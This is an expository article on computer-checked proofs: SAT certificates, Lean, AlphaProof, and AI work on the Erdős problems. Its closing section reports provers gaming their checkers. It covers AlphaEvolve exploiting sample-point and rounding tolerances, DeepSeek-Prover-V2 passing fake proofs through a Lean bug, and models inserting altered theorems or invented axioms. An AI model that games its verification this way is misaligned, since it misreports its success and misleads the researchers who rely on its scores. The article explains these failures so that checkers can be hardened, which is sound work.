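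### The four-colour theorem

Twenty years earlier, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. This is also a claim of non-existence, because it means that no map needs a fifth colour. Their proof starts by turning the map into a network, with a point for each region and a connection for each shared border. It then supposes that some such network needs five colours and takes the smallest one.

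A smallest network of this kind can't contain a point with only three neighbours. If it did, someone could remove the point, colour the rest with four colours, and put the point back in a colour that its neighbours don't use. A point with four neighbours takes more work, because they may use all four colours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the point. If no path of red and green points joins the red neighbour to the green one, swapping the two colours on all such paths from the red neighbour frees red for the middle point. If a path does join them, it and the middle point form a loop that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, and swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side frees blue.

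In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that made a mistake in handling points with five neighbours. It took eleven years for someone to find it. Appel and Haken replaced that case with 1,482 larger patterns. They showed that every network they needed to consider contains at least one of these patterns, and used a computer to show that a smallest counterexample can't contain any. They wrote that the proof "cannot be checked without the aid of a computer".

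Many mathematicians were uneasy about the proof's reliance on a computer, but the human part was arguably weaker. In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues call the computer possibly "a necessary evil" and find it more disturbing that, as far as they know, nobody had independently checked all of the part meant for people. That part uses 487 rules, according to *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009). Robertson and his colleagues began to read the proof, soon gave up, and spent a year writing their own, with 633 patterns and 32 rules. They used a formal language to write the part that people previously had to check, which a person could now check in a few months and a computer in a few minutes. Georges Gonthier later verified the whole theorem in the proof assistant Coq.

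The computer's part of their proof is still a long list of cases. For each pattern, the program works out which colourings of the surrounding ring of points extend inwards. Robertson and colleagues label the connections instead of the points, using three labels, so a ring of 14 connections has up to 3^14, or about 4.8 million, labellings. Unlike EQP's long search, which ended in 15 steps that people could study, this one ends only in a report that the pattern passed, so a reader has to trust the program or write another.

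### A small case by hand

SAT solvers can do better, because they can record their reasoning as they go. A SAT solver takes a list of *clauses* about variables that can be true or false. Each clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold, and the solver looks for values that satisfy all the clauses.

As a small example, try to divide the numbers 1 to 5 into two classes, red and blue, so that neither class contains a, b and a + b. The numbers a and b may be equal, so 1 and 2 can't share a class, because 1 + 1 = 2. For each number there is one variable, which is true if the number is red. Six sums matter:

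1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 4 = 5, 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 3 = 5.

Each sum gives two clauses, "at least one of these numbers is red" and "at least one of these numbers is blue", for a total of twelve.

Suppose that 1 is red. Then 2 is blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 is red, because 2 + 2 = 4. Since 1 and 4 are red, 3 must be blue (1 + 3 = 4) and so must 5 (1 + 4 = 5). But 2, 3 and 5 are then all blue, and 2 + 3 = 5. If 1 is blue, the same argument works with the colours exchanged. So no division of the numbers 1 to 5 exists. The numbers 1 to 4 do have one, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue.

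The solver's *proof log* for this problem needs only two lines:

1. 1 is not red.
2. Contradiction.

To check a line, a program assumes the opposite and follows the forced choices, as above. If it reaches a contradiction, it accepts the line and can use it to check later lines. Line 1 passes because "1 is red" forces 2, 3 and 5 to be blue. Line 2 passes because 1 must now be blue, and the forced choices lead to a contradiction without any further assumption. The checker never has to guess, however many dead ends the solver explored before it wrote the log.

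### From a question to a checked log

For decades mathematicians didn't know whether the whole numbers can be divided into two classes so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, three numbers with a² + b² = c². The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that such a division exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but is impossible for those up to 7,825, and therefore for all the whole numbers. A program can check a division of the first 7,824 numbers within a second. The impossibility proof was produced in six steps.

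1. **Encode.** Each number gets a variable and each triple two clauses, as in the small example. This gives 18,944 clauses for the numbers up to 7,825, only 14 more than for 7,824, because 7,825 belongs to just seven triples.
2. **Simplify and remove symmetries.** If a number belongs to only one triple, it can go in whichever class breaks that triple, so the triple can be dropped. Repeating this leaves 14,672 clauses. The two classes are also interchangeable, so Heule and colleagues put 2,520, the number that occurs in the most triples, in a fixed class.
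3. **Split.** A program divides the problem into a million *cubes*, each of which fixes the classes of certain numbers. It then splits each cube again, which gives billions of smaller problems. In the example with the numbers 1 to 5, "1 is red" and "1 is blue" would be two cubes.
4. **Solve.** Solvers work on the cubes in parallel. When one reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. This took about two days on 800 processor cores.
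5. **Log.** The solvers record the added clauses. The full log came to almost 200 terabytes, and Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild it.
6. **Check.** A separate program goes through the log, which took about four processor-years according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019).

Removing symmetries needs a special kind of log entry. Exchanging the colours in any solution gives another solution, so if there are any solutions, at least one has 2,520 red. Adding the clause "2,520 is red" is therefore safe, even though it doesn't follow from the other clauses. The log format DRAT, which Heule and colleagues used, permits steps that discard solutions as long as a simple test shows that they can't discard all of them.

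The checker could itself have a bug. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a checker that its developers, Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp, proved correct in Coq. To test it, they recreated the Pythagorean proof with the solver iGlucose and converted the logs to a more detailed format, in which each step lists the earlier clauses it needs. The verified checker confirmed in 12 minutes that the million cubes cover every case. It also checked each cube's log. The detailed logs filled 389 terabytes, but the checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory.

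Solving had taken 508 processor-days and checking took 2,608, so the certificate saved no computing time. But it meant nobody had to trust the solver, a large program full of shortcuts that make it fast. The conversion program didn't have to be right either, since a faulty log would fail the check.

### What SAT solvers have ruled out

Each of these theorems has two halves, an object that exists and a proof that the next one does not.

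| Problem | Possible | Impossible | Size of the proof or search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős discrepancy, bound 2 (2014) | 1,160 terms | 1,161 terms | about 13 gigabytes |
| Pythagorean triples, two classes (2016) | up to 7,824 | up to 7,825 | almost 200 terabytes |
| Schur's problem, five classes (2017) | up to 160 | up to 161 | over 2 petabytes, compressed |
| Keller's conjecture (2020) | dimension 8 | dimension 7 | about 200 gigabytes |
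| Points with no empty hexagon (2024) | 29 points | 30 points | 17,300 processor-hours |

The discrepancy problem concerns sequences of +1s and −1s. If you add up every d-th term from the start, for any d, the running total must stay between −2 and 2. Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa found a sequence of 1,160 terms that meets this condition and proved that every longer sequence violates it.

Schur's problem extends the small example to more classes. The largest possible ranges for one, two, three and four classes end at 1, 4, 13 and 44. In *Schur Number Five* (2017), Marijn Heule proved that the range for five classes ends at 160, and certified the proof with a checker verified in the ACL2 proof system. The check took about 36 processor-years, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems*. Heule thinks the value for six classes may be beyond any computational method.

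Keller conjectured in 1930 that in any tiling of space by equal cubes, two of them must share a whole face. In two dimensions, rows of square tiles can slide past one another, but the squares within a row still share sides. Oskar Perron proved the conjecture for up to six dimensions in 1940, and John Mackey found an eight-dimensional tiling that violates it in 2002. Joshua Brakensiek, Heule, Mackey and David Narváez proved it for the remaining case, seven dimensions, in 2020. Earlier mathematicians had shown that the conjecture fails there only if one of three finite networks contains 128 points that are all connected to one another, and a SAT solver showed that none of them does.

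The hexagon problem is about points in the plane, no three of them on a line. An empty hexagon is a convex hexagon with six of the points as its corners and no other point inside. Mark Overmars had found 29 points without one, and in 2024 Heule and Manfred Scheucher proved that 30 points always contain one. There are infinitely many ways to place 30 points, but whether a hexagon is empty depends only on whether each triple of points runs clockwise or anticlockwise. Thirty points form 4,060 triples, so 4,060 basic variables can describe any placement.

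In a variant of Schur's problem, a and b must be different. For two classes, the range then ends at 8 instead of 4. Five classes can cover the numbers up to 196, and a 1952 conjecture held that this was the limit. Heule suggested in 2017 that proving this would be more realistic than finding the sixth Schur number. He still expected the formula to be much harder, because sums like 1 + 1 = 2 no longer count, and they produce the two-number clauses that started the chain of forced choices in the small example. But the conjecture now seems to be false, so anyone trying to prove it could have spent years of computing in vain. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) cites a draft by Fred Rowley titled "Weak Schur number five exceeds two hundred", and Rowley has published his division. A program can check such a division of the numbers up to 201 by looking at only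 10,000 sums.

### Errors in the encoding

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* describes its result as a formal verification of the Pythagorean theorem "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct". The condition is needed because a log proves only that certain clauses contradict one another, so whether those clauses describe the problem has to be checked separately.

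A mistake that only makes the formula easier to satisfy can't invalidate a proof that no solution exists. If an encoder leaves out a Pythagorean triple and the resulting formula has no solution, neither does the correct one. Heule and Scheucher rely on this. Their clauses about clockwise and anticlockwise triples allow some patterns that no real set of points can produce, but every pattern they allow contains an empty hexagon, so the theorem holds for real points.

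An extra constraint can make a solvable problem look impossible. Suppose a slip in the small example turned 2 + 2 = 4 into two constraints, the right one and 1 + 1 = 4. Then 1 and 4 would need different colors, but coloring 1 red forces 2 to be blue and 4 to be red. The solver would report that even the numbers 1 to 4 can't be divided and would write a valid log, although {1, 4} and {2, 3} is a correct division.

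An easy way to test an encoding is to run it on a size known to have a solution and check the result against the original problem. The Pythagorean encoding passes this test at 7,824. A wrong constraint that rules out all solutions at 7,825 would often rule them out at 7,824 too, but the test would miss a constraint that goes wrong only for the last number. Because the test can miss such errors, it also helps if a second person writes an encoding from the problem statement alone.

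A proof assistant can fully verify the step from the original question to the formula. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp did this for the Pythagorean problem in 2018. They stated the original question in Coq and proved that the formula represents it and that the symmetry-breaking step is valid. In 2023 Joshua Clune used Lean, another proof assistant, to verify the theorem that reduces Keller's conjecture to finite networks. Bernardo Subercaseaux, Heule and colleagues formalized the hexagon theorem in Lean in 2024. Their proof covers the geometry and the encoding, and relies on a separate verified checker for the fact that the formula has no solution.

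Some large case checks still have neither a log nor a formal proof. One is in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026), which proves a much stronger version of the theorem behind the four-colour proof. Earlier proofs found one removable pattern, or a short loop that serves the same purpose. This one finds a number proportional to the size of the network, which lets a program colour n points in about n log n steps instead of n². The proof uses more than 8,200 patterns, and its programs cover more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods by handling them in groups. The run takes a couple of hours on 256 cores.

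To verify the result, a reader has to follow the argument that the algorithms cover every case, compare the pseudocode with the published C++ code, and run the code. Inoue and colleagues say that a formal proof would need a proof system with an accepted formal account of C++, because the computation is too large for a slower language. They also asked Gemini, Google's language model, to check the work, but say this is no guarantee. If the program produced a detailed log, a small checker could read it without anyone having to reason about C++, but someone would have to design a log that stays manageable for a case analysis of this size.

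### Many small searches in one proof

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules. The fifth Busy Beaver value, S(5), is the largest number of steps that a machine with five states and two symbols can take, starting from a blank tape, before it stops. By 1990 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and any computer can confirm this by running it. To show that this is the maximum, someone has to prove that every machine of this size that runs longer never stops.

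There are 21^10, or about 17 trillion, possible tables of rules. In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge completed a proof in Coq that S(5) is 47,176,870, and published its paper the following year. The proof adds a rule to a table only when a machine needs it, which reduces the number of tables to 181,385,789. Programs called *deciders* then classify the machines. Each decider returns "stops", "never stops" or "don't know", and the collaboration proved in Coq that the definite answers are correct. If a decider returns "don't know", the machine goes to the next decider.

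A machine never stops if there is a set of situations that includes the starting one, includes none where the machine stops, and is such that each step from a situation in the set leads to another in the set. For example, suppose that a machine in a certain state reads 0, writes 1, moves right and stays in the same state. If there are only 0s from its position rightwards, it will always find another 0. The set consists of all situations in which the machine is in that state with only 0s from its position rightwards. Deciders search for such sets automatically. They left thirteen machines unresolved, and the contributors proved by separate arguments that each of these runs for ever.

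Coq also checks that the enumeration is complete, because the final theorem covers all machines with five states and a gap would leave it unproved. The same method may not work for six states, where one machine, Antihydra, stops only if a simple sequence of numbers behaves in a way that mathematicians don't know how to predict.

Contributors to the Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao started in September 2024, asked millions of questions like Robbins's. They listed the 4,694 equations that use a single operation ∘ at most four times. For each of the 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 ordered pairs of distinct equations, they asked whether the first equation implies the second.

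Showing that one equation implies another takes a derivation like EQP's, and showing that it doesn't takes a counterexample. For example, the equation x ∘ y = y ∘ x does not imply (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z). Take the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and let x ∘ y be −(x + y) modulo 3, the rule that gave the third point on a line in the cap set problem. Swapping x and y makes no difference, but (0 ∘ 0) ∘ 1 = 0 ∘ 1 = 2, while 0 ∘ (0 ∘ 1) = 0 ∘ 2 = 1. One small table like this can settle thousands of pairs at once, because it refutes every implication from an equation it satisfies to one it breaks. Derivations also combine, since if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

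Volunteers ran theorem provers and searched for tables on their own computers, and Lean checked every contribution, so it didn't matter who had sent a proof or which program had found it. By April 2025 Lean had confirmed an answer for every pair. About 37 per cent of the implications are true. Some of the false ones have no finite counterexample, so searching finite tables could not refute them. Contributors had to construct infinite counterexamples and prove in Lean that they work.

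## Checking a proof line by line: Lean and the systems trained against it

The Equational Theories Project could accept proofs from strangers because Lean checks a proof in the same way whoever wrote it. Three lines of Lean show how this works:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := by
  exact ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a number n as odd if there is some whole number k with n = 2k + 1. The second line names a theorem and gives its *statement*, that 3 is odd. The word "by" introduces *tactics*, small programs that build a proof. In the third line, `exact` supplies the witness k = 1, and `decide` confirms by calculation that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.

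The tactics produce a *proof term*, a data structure that holds the whole argument. Here it is a pair containing the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. Lean treats each statement as a type, which is a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. The *kernel* checks that the term has the type given by the statement. If the author writes 2 instead of 1, the equation becomes 3 = 5 and Lean rejects the proof.

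In Lean, a proof about all numbers is a function. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the example of a proof that the square of an odd number is odd in his 2026 talk *Lean*. The proof takes any n and a witness k such that n = 2k + 1, and returns the witness 2k² + 2k for n², because (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. This one finite proof covers infinitely many numbers, which no list of tested cases could do.

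An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three: logically equivalent statements are equal, mathematicians may treat objects linked by an equivalence relation as one object, and they may pick an element from any nonempty collection. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem relies on. If an author marks an unfinished step with `sorry`, Lean adds an extra axiom to the list.

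The tactics, and any person or language model that chooses them, only search for a proof term. If a tactic is faulty, the kernel normally rejects the term it produces. The kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++, according to *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), and programmers have written independent replacements for it in other languages. Apart from kernel bugs and deliberate fakes, a reader who runs the kernel only has to do the reading that Pollack described, and can now use a command to list the axioms.

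### AlphaProof

An automatic verdict can also serve as a training signal. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which DeepMind modelled on AlphaZero. AlphaZero could start every game of Go from the same empty board, but a program that learns to prove theorems needs many different starting statements, and people had translated relatively few into Lean. AlphaProof's training addressed this shortage first.

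1. **Translate.** A language model based on Gemini turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations changed the problem, but a mistranslated statement is still something to prove or disprove, so it was still useful for training.
2. **Prepare the network.** A network with 3 billion parameters trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Given the goals that remain in a proof, it suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.
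3. **Search.** The program tries the suggested tactics in Lean. Each one that works leads to a new set of goals. If a tactic splits a goal into parts, the search has to prove all of them.
4. **Score.** Each tactic costs one point, and an attempt ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. After a split only the longest branch counts, so two parts that need three and five more tactics cost five points, not eight. This favours splits into parts of similar difficulty.
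5. **Learn.** The program tries either to prove or to disprove each statement, chosen at random. The network learns from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts. This phase took about 80,000 days of processor time on Google's specialised chips, equivalent to 4,000 chips for 20 days.
6. **Train on the target.** For a very hard problem, a generator writes variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and the program repeats the loop on those before returning to the original.

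AlphaProof's network scores partial proofs by estimating how many steps remain. FunSearch had no such score. A bad estimate wastes search time, but it can't get a false proof accepted, because only Lean's check determines whether a proof is complete.

On past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved 33.2 per cent with two minutes on one chip per problem and 43.7 per cent with twelve hours. Training on the problems themselves, at an average of 500 chip-days each, raised this to 58.3 per cent. It did far better in number theory (75.7 per cent) than in combinatorics (20.3 per cent).

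DeepMind then tried the 2024 Olympiad. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Four of the five required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three problems after two to three days of training on each, whereas human contestants have only hours. One of the three was the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold.

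### What provers do now

Competition problems no longer separate the best systems from one another. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 Olympiad. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. AxiomProver solved eight of them while the competition was running, according to the timeline in *About* by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

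Many newer provers are large language models that write long stretches of proof and read Lean's error messages, instead of searching for a proof one tactic at a time. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes an open model from the Chinese company Meituan that first tries to write the whole proof. If repeated attempts fail, it writes an outline that proves the theorem from several unproved lemmas, then tries to prove each lemma separately. It solved 41.5 per cent of a large set of Putnam problems with at most 220 attempts at each.

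Provers have also moved on to open questions. In December 2026, Накануне.RU's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* reported that researchers at Google and the University of Illinois had used Gemini 4 Carbon to prove that eight smaller copies of any three-dimensional convex body are enough to cover it. The question dates from 1957, and a cube needs all eight, one for each corner. A second Gemini system translated the proof into Lean. In November a mathematician at Anthropic posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he admits he does not yet fully understand the proof.

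### The Erdős problems

The best-documented test bed for these systems is a collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He left thousands of questions in more than a thousand papers and many letters, and offered cash prizes for solving some of them. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* explains that they suit language models because most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where the models do relatively well, and because they range from minor puzzles to famous problems.

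In October 2025 mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the open problems, and it pointed him to a paper that had already solved it. Scientific American recounts that he and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another eleven. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a published solution. The answers were correct and useful, but other mathematicians had found them first. Over the following months AI tools helped move about 100 problems to the solved column, most of them through similar literature searches.

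The same thing happened with a proof that a model wrote on its own. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Erdős problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. He said that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved on its own and that no human had solved before. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

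In early January 2026 the two friends used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and Barreto had Aristotle check the argument. This time nobody found an earlier solution, though Tao noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs. He wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt.

Lean accepts a correct proof whether the theorem is new or was proved in 1977, so it could not have distinguished problem 333 from problem 728. Only a literature search could do that, as with the 48-product matrix schemes. Even a thorough search can miss an earlier proof, so finding none is weaker evidence that a result is new than Lean's check is that the proof is correct.

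The problem grows as proofs become easier to produce. In late November 2026 an engineering student in France launched Left to Solve, a site where anyone can set an AI agent to work on open problems and Lean checks the results. Within days it reported 2,616 solutions. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that the site puts already known results and proofs of misstated problems in separate categories. Many of the problems come from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, not from lists of famous questions.

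Even a new proof that Lean accepts needs some reading before it counts as a result. In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues announced in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that a DeepMind agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems in Lean, at a few hundred dollars each. A simpler agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it, later solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest. Adamczewski and Bloom found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine were Lean statements from seven problems, some covering only parts or variants. Four of the seven problems were clearly resolved, two remain open, and whether the other was resolved depends on how one reads the word "density" in the question.

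Bloom and Tao maintain the database of Erdős problems, and Willems charts its changes over time in *Erdős problems in the AI era*. On 17 October 2026 it listed 1,221 problems, of which 576 were resolved. It recorded Lean solutions for 318 problems, including five whose status nobody had yet updated. The resolved share had risen from 35.5 per cent in September 2025 to 47.2 per cent. But the list grew by 229 problems in that time, and the number unresolved rose from 640 to 645. These figures include solutions from both people and machines, and Willems warns that they don't show which ones involved AI.

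They also give an obscure puzzle the same weight as a famous conjecture. Bloom has criticised the list as a benchmark because many of the problems AI solved were forgotten ones that needed only small changes to well-known methods. In 2026 he chose 68 open problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI, he estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that calibre. Given $300 and up to 72 hours for each problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method, and that experts can need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

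### Lean or a human reader

Expert review is expensive, and every new batch of proofs needs it again. In the second round of First Proof, a test that used unpublished results from mathematicians' own research, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. With a limit of $300 per problem, Bloom's 68 problems cost at most $20,400 for each model, including the search and formalization as well as the check. But the First Proof referees also judged the submissions' novelty, exposition and citation accuracy, and they could ask for revisions where Lean would simply reject a proof.

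The work needed to formalize a proof in Lean depends heavily on what Mathlib contains. In March 2026 it had 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions, but Freer and Subramanian write that research projects routinely have to build missing parts before they can even state their target theorem. One missing result can take more work than the theorem itself. De Moura is more optimistic and estimates that Mathlib needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover modern research mathematics. Both can be right, because definitions are enough to state a theorem, while a proof may also need hundreds of standard results that nobody has formalized. A model can therefore find a correct argument and still fail to get it through Lean, so the failure is only weak evidence against the argument. A Russian news report on DeepMind's agent, *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026),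 notes that the agent's successes are concentrated in areas where the library is well developed.

People can check a single important result faster than it can be formalized in Lean. When OpenAI published its counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture on 20 May 2026, nine mathematicians vouched for it in a companion paper the same day. A Lean version of 1.2 million lines followed in July. Of the 576 resolved Erdős problems, 263 still have no recorded solution in Lean.

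Checking a proof in Lean is worth the delay when reading it leaves doubt about whether it is correct. The mathematician Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 on one theorem and still had what he called "small lingering doubts" about its proof. He challenged people who write formal proofs to verify it, and a team led by Johan Commelin did so in Lean with only minor corrections. A Lean proof is also easier to revise. Freer and Subramanian cite Tao's example of improving a constant in a bound from 12 to 11. The author changes the number, and Lean flags every later step that needs attention.

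The case for Lean is strongest for long machine-written papers. Bloom complains of papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI system wrote and checked the proof, and which no human has read or will read. Asking for a Lean proof moves the work of checking back to the author. Someone who receives many such proofs should therefore require Lean and have experts only check the statement and search the literature. For one short proof in an area that Mathlib covers poorly, two good referees will probably give an answer sooner.

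## When the checker can be fooled

Anyone who relies on a Lean proof is trusting the kernel, the program that checked it. In July and August 2026 Lean's developers fixed several faults that had let the kernel accept proofs of false statements, and most of the people who found the faults had help from AI models. Less strict checkers are easier to fool, and a search can fool them without anyone intending it.

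### Conditions tested at sample points

While running AlphaEvolve on their 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues noticed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was a scoring program that tested a condition only at separate points, although the condition was supposed to hold everywhere. Another was a set-up that used cheap language models, whose answers were unreliable.

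A search can exploit the gaps between the points a checker tests. Suppose a function f must never fall below 0 between x = 0 and x = 1, a lower average is better, and the checker tests only x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The best valid answer is f = 0, with an average of 0. But f(x) = −100 sin²(10πx) is also 0 at all eleven points, and its average is −50. Replacing 100 with 1,000 gives −500, and larger multipliers lower the average without limit. The clearest sign of such a flaw in the checker is a score that beats a proven limit, but a search that exploits a small flaw may produce a score that looks like an ordinary record.

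If the checker tests more points, the function can still pass by oscillating faster. Fresh random points are better because the function can't be fitted to them in advance, but a function that is negative on a thousandth of the interval would still pass 100 random tests about 90 per cent of the time.

The checker also needs a guarantee about f between the points, and a limit on the slope can supply it. If f never changes by more than L per unit of x, and the points are a distance h apart, then f can't fall more than Lh/2 below its value at the nearest point. With L = 1 and h = 0.1, a checker that requires at least 0.05 at every point proves that f is never negative. This checker is sound, but it rejects the correct answer f = 0. Moving the points closer together lowers the required value, so at h = 0.001 the function f = 0.0005 passes. Someone has to prove the limit on the slope, because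 an estimate from samples could miss a steeper slope between them.

Rounding causes a similar problem. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, so programmers usually let a candidate violate the condition by a tiny amount, and the search then finds candidates that use up this allowance. Suppose the task is to fit rods into a space of length 1, the score is their total length, and the checker tolerates overlaps of up to a millionth. Two rods that fill the space and overlap by a millionth score 1.000001, which is impossible. The remedy, as with AlphaEvolve's matrix scheme, is to replace the decimals with exact fractions and test again with no allowance. If a rod is too long, the program can shorten it slightly, and the corrected score is valid.

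Fractions can't represent numbers such as √2 or π exactly. *Interval arithmetic* handles these by storing a lower and an upper bound for each quantity and always rounding outwards, so that the true value lies between them. For example, suppose a program checks whether √2 + √3 is greater than π. Working to two decimal places, it places √2 between 1.41 and 1.42 and √3 between 1.73 and 1.74, so the sum is between 3.14 and 3.16. Since π is between 3.14 and 3.15, the ranges overlap and the comparison is inconclusive. With three decimal places, the sum is between 3.146 and 3.148 and π is between 3.141 and 3.142, so the sum is greater. If two quantities are exactly equal, their ranges overlap at any precision, and someone has to prove the equality in another way.

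Interval arithmetic also covers the points between samples, because it can evaluate f on a whole range of x at once. In the sine example, x between 0 and 0.1 gives f between −100 and 0, so the checker does not confirm that f is never negative.

A second checker, written separately, can catch programming errors in the first. Georgiev and colleagues computed the sizes of their Kakeya sets for several primes and compared them with a formula Deep Think had derived. The match gave them some confidence in Deep Think's proof.

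Exact checkers are often too slow to run on every candidate, so a team may use a quick approximate one during the search and an exact one at the end. The final check protects the published claim, but if the quick checker accepts wrong answers, the search may spend all its time refining answers that the exact one will reject.

### Proofs that never passed the kernel

Several programs besides the kernel have to work correctly for a scoreboard to record accurately whether a language model has solved a problem. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, the `apply?` tactic could report success when the kernel had not accepted any theorem. The tactic left an unproved placeholder in the proof, and a second error suppressed Lean's usual warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model, to this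 bug. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and two were for Putnam problems.

DeepSeek's researchers had themselves reported that the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model exploited the bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find any loophole that raises their reward.

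Scoring programs missed these proofs because they looked only for error messages and the word `sorry` in the text. Neither check shows whether the finished theorem depends on a placeholder, but its list of axioms does. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled in their experiments. They used a version of Lean older than the fix. They compared plain sampling, in which the model writes many proofs of the same theorem, with a tree search guided partly by the share of attempts that compile. A fake proof therefore raised the final score and, in the tree search, also steered the search.

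On the Putnam problems, with 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 of the model's successes under plain sampling and 11 under tree search. With 128 attempts it removed 8 and 19, so more attempts produced more fakes under both methods. Vamshi and Yang do not blame tree search for the difference between the two methods.

A proof can also satisfy the kernel and still prove the wrong theorem. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports that a complete Lean file may contain an altered version of the theorem, an axiom that the model invented, or surrounding code that changes how Lean reads the statement. Compiling the file catches none of these. The paper adds a program that parses the given statement and the submitted proof and requires the two to match, and it uses the result in both training and scoring. The person who sets the problem can make a similar mistake. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point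 out that if an axiom in the problem file or in a file it imports states the target theorem, any prover can finish by citing it. They advise evaluators to forbid axioms in both places.

The security company Trail of Bits deliberately produced a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes the fault behind it, which the company found while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. Lean's `native_decide` tactic runs compiled code and trusts the answer. For one text-handling function, the compiled version and the logical definition gave different results on an extreme input. That contradiction can be used to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

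In the editor, the "theorem" had the blue check marks that Lean shows beside a proved statement. According to Lean's reference manual, the marks mean that the kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The kernel had correctly accepted such a proof, but the proof relied on an axiom that `native_decide` had added, which the command `#print axioms` listed. The developers merged a repair for the most dangerous part of the problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

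Listing the axioms is enough protection against an honest mistake but not against a hostile file, because a Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, programs that run inside Lean while it processes the file and can interfere with what it reports. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Jason Rute wrote that a tool for checking such files could wrongly reject a few unusual proofs but must never wrongly accept one.

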